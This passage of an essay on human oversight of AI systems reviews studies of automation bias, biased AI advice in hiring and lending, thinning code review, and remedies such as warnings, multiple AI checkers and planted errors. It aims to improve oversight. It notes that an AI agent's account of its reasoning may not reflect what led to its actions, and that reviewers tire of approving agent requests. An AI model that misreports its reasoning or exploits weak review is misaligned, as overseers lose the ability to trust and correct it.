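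The same number, 45.5%, happens to appear in a separate study that Bauer cites, in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for that share of the errors they made with AI help. Because the figure is a share of errors, not diagnoses, the AI could have reduced total mistakes and still have caused nearly half of those that remained.

### Recruiters and lenders with a discriminatory adviser

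Unlike a wrong diagnosis, discrimination usually isn't visible in a single case. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers would prevent it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany.

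The applicants were real people, drawn from 528 members of the public who had earlier done timed addition and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to "hire" for the addition or "lend" to in the game. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their choices had done.

About a third of the professionals chose without AI advice. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each characteristic raised or lowered an applicant's grade, so a bias against women appeared next to the word "Female".

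The professionals followed the generic AI, which discriminated, as readily as the fair one. When they chose alone, they slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. The fair AI did not remove the nationality bias, partly because German professionals tended to prefer Germans and Italian professionals tended to prefer Italians.

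In the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, the professionals mostly disregarded the AI's grades. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

The participants largely ignored the AI but still discriminated in the way it suggested. The 477 people made 12 choices each, and across more than 5,700 choices a small push in the same direction shows up clearly, even if nobody felt that the AI had changed their mind. Their independence probably diluted the AI's bias compared with letting it choose alone, but it did so by mixing in their own biases.

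The experiment rewarded discrimination to some extent, because following the generic AI paid, and this limits what it can show about an employer that rewards fairness. In follow-up interviews, however, 13 of the participants described similar pressure at work and said they saw their role as representing the employer's view. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, which a bank could do from records it already keeps.

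### 802 developers and twice the code

Reviewers in laboratory experiments have a fixed number of cases, but a real reviewer's workload grows as AI makes drafting faster. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied this at a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product.

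The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level because more developers also contributed. The number of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5, so each had about twice the load.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
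|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month from early 2025 to April 2026. For every 100 changes at the start of that period there were about 310 at the end, and the number with a human comment rose from roughly 39 to 65. Approvals without a comment roughly doubled per reviewer, and the number of changes that no person had reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

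There was no obvious harm. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the human reviews may never have caught much, since more than half of them were silent approvals even before the target. The study can't separate these explanations, because the company didn't assign AI tools at random and nobody knew how many errors the code contained.

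Public software projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 224 organisations that develop AI on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 80% of changes with no trace of AI had a formal review by another person. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that it came mainly from a few prolific people. The review rate fell below 30% for contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably because they run many AI agents. Their rate was about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written changes, so AI is only part of the reason it is low.

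### Why reviewers miss errors

In the medical trials, the doctors who received flawed suggestions got wrong advice at least a quarter of the time. Few companies would deploy a system that inaccurate. A reviewer who sees one error in 200 outputs has much less reason to stay alert, so reviewers may well catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary work than in experiments.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) examines the trade-off between time spent checking and errors missed. An AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked AI-drafted material against company accounts. Looking up a line of the accounts counted as three minutes, and missing an error counted as ten hours. Nine lookups caught every planted error, three caught 48% and one caught 32%. On those figures, a full check takes 27 minutes and is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. When the experimenters told the reviewer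 the true error rate, it made about one and a half more lookups each time the rate doubled.

People may not behave like Claude, but they face the same trade-off. At an error rate of 0.5%, a person would spend 90 hours on full checks to find one error and prevent ten hours of damage. A reviewer who starts to skim may therefore be responding sensibly to what her employer seems to want. An employer that wants every draft checked in full at that error rate must believe that an error does far more than ten hours of damage. It should tell the reviewer this and give her enough time for full checks.

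Having more time isn't enough to ensure that reviewers catch errors. The doctors in Pakistan averaged twelve and a half minutes per patient, several times what a busy loan officer gets, and they still missed errors. The difficulty of checking matters too, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A reviewer can compare a fee with a price list in seconds, but testing a plausible argument about why a patient has chest pain may take as long as making the diagnosis from scratch.

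The same review finds that explaining an AI's recommendation doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and can raise trust in wrong answers. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, reports its writers' own experiment, in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations despite several rounds of practice and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which users took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Deloitte's false footnotes could have reassured readers in the same way until someone searched for the books.

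Reviewers may also get worse over time. Mitchell and colleagues build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a task, its operator practises less and knows less about what is going on, so she is least prepared when she has to step in. In the mammogram study, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners. If beginners learn to read scans with the answer already on the screen, fewer may reach that level. But the radiologists read only 50 mammograms, so the study can't show whether years of working with AI would have this effect.

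AI agents make each of these problems harder. An agent may search files, write code, call other software and revise its plan before anyone sees a result. If it takes 40 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, about a third of its runs will contain at least one mistake, assuming the mistakes are independent. The reviewer has to find it among 40 steps, most of which look fine. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who keep getting requests for permission stop reading what they approve. They also cite evidence that experienced developers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. Reading the agent's account of its reasoning may not solve this, because the account may not reflect what led to its actions.

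The position paper reports no experiment, and much of the research behind it concerns older kinds of automation. The software company's figures fit the paper's argument about volume better than its argument about failing skills, which the company's data couldn't test.

### When a better system makes review worse

Suppose a firm's AI system produces 10,000 letters a month, of which 2% are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones. The firm then installs a better model that gets only 0.5% of letters wrong, but the reviewers relax and catch 30% of the wrong ones. Each review takes three minutes.

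| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong letters | 200 | 50 |
| Stopped by reviewers | 120 | 15 |
| Sent to clients | 80 | 35 |
| Review time for each error stopped | About 4 hours | About 33 hours |

Clients are better off because they receive less than half as many wrong letters as before. Even without review, the firm would send out 50 wrong letters, which is still fewer than before. Whether stopping 15 errors is worth 500 hours of review depends on how much harm those errors would have done. Review takes about 33 hours for each error it stops, which most firms would accept to prevent an overdose but few would to correct a misspelled street name.

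However, sending more letters could erase this improvement. If cheaper drafting led the firm to send 3.1 times as many, the same increase the software company saw, about 108 errors would get through each month. The total would pass the previous 80 at around 23,000 letters a month.

A sudden fault would be worse. Suppose an update pushes the new model's error rate back up to 2% and nobody notices for a month. Reviewers who still catch only 30% of errors would let 140 wrong letters through, far more than ever got through with the old model. A firm that monitors only the number of errors reaching clients would have seen steady improvement until the update.

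### Where human review helps

Review adds least when the AI is better at the task than the reviewer. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial with 50 doctors, compared doctors who could use a language model with doctors who had only the usual references. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model evidently failed to use much of the information it could have given them.

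This study tested assistance, since the doctors decided whether and how to consult the model, but it casts doubt on the assumption that adding a person must improve the result. Gaube and colleagues distinguish an overseer who detects errors from a human-AI pair that outperforms either alone, which is a more demanding goal. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues among the evidence that overseers can miss wrong outputs or fail to act on them.

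Human reviewers add more when they have information the system lacks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of AI agents in science, describes agents that assessed 72 student research projects. The agents reliably found technical, coding and data problems but missed problems that depended on interpretation and context, which the human reviewers could supply. In another study it describes, an agent and a human audit each checked 340 statistical claims and agreed on 86% of them. A further check of the disagreements found mistakes on both sides, so relying on either audit alone would have left errors in place. The Parliament Magazine article also mentions child welfare staff who corrected wrong algorithmic advice, but it doesn't say how often.

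This pattern fits several of the cases above. The plumber who reads Garfield's draft knows whether he received a part payment, and the warehouse reviewer can find out that a slow worker spent eight shifts among bulky goods. A doctor who sees only the answers that Doctronic's AI collected has no such independent information, however well qualified she is.

### Remedies and what they cost

The best-tested remedy for language models is a warning attached to each answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors who had training in AI. They assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each case. The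 rating averaged the verdicts of three language models from different families.

Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a worthwhile gain, perhaps half the size of the drop that flawed advice caused in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different doctors and models. The design doesn't show whether the general accuracy figure or the coloured light made the difference.

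The warnings may work less well outside a trial. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so other language models were not especially likely to make the same ones. In real use, the models might all make the same mistake, and a green light beside a wrong answer could make a doctor more confident in it. Running three extra models on every case also costs money, though much less than a second doctor.

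Using several AI checkers does catch more errors than using one. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI systems. The best system found 71 and the worst 30, but together they found 93. For all seven errors they missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of altering it. A firm could have its human reviewers look for missing information, such as the end date that the Hong Kong chatbot left off its savings rate. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would determine how much time people spend on sound work.

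Training alone appears insufficient. All the doctors in the two ChatGPT trials had received it, and the errors still affected them. Neither trial had an untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell how much the training helped. Evidence from science publishing suggests that gains may be modest. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a meta-analysis of randomised trials in which efforts to improve peer reviewers' work raised its quality by 0.20 standard deviations, conventionally a small effect.

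A more direct approach is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people agree with a machine more readily when they see its answer before forming their own. The Commission's experiment is a reason for caution, because the AI influenced participants even though they had all first recorded which characteristics they valued in an applicant. However, stating a general preference commits a reviewer much less than writing down a decision on the case, and neither ChatGPT trial tested having reviewers decide first.

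Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's draft gives up most of the time that the AI was supposed to save. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes to work out her own answer and three to check a draft, deciding first on all 10,000 letters would take at least 2,500 hours instead of 500. A firm could do it for 300 letters a month, which would take 75 hours. That would keep reviewers in practice and show how often their independent answers differ from the AI's, but it would protect few of the clients who receive the other 9,700. Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate pauses at important steps. These ideas are sensible but still need trials in this setting.

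Planting known errors in ordinary work would make errors less rare for reviewers. Researchers have used planted errors to measure how well reviewers catch them, but the trials described here did not test whether planting errors keeps reviewers alert. The measurement alone would be valuable to most firms. Suppose the firm with the new model adds 100 wrong letters to its 10,000. Reviewers would meet an error about once in 67 letters instead of once in 200. If they caught 30 of the planted errors, the firm would know, before a faulty update did any damage, that they probably catch between 22% and 40% of errors of that kind.

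The additional reviewing would take only five hours. Writing convincing errors would take longer, and the errors would have to resemble the model's real mistakes, since a reviewer who spots an absurd fee may still overlook a missing clause. Reviewers might resent the tests if managers punished them for misses caused by an impossible workload. The firm would also need a reliable way to remove the planted letters from the queue, because reviewers who catch 30 of them will approve the other 70.
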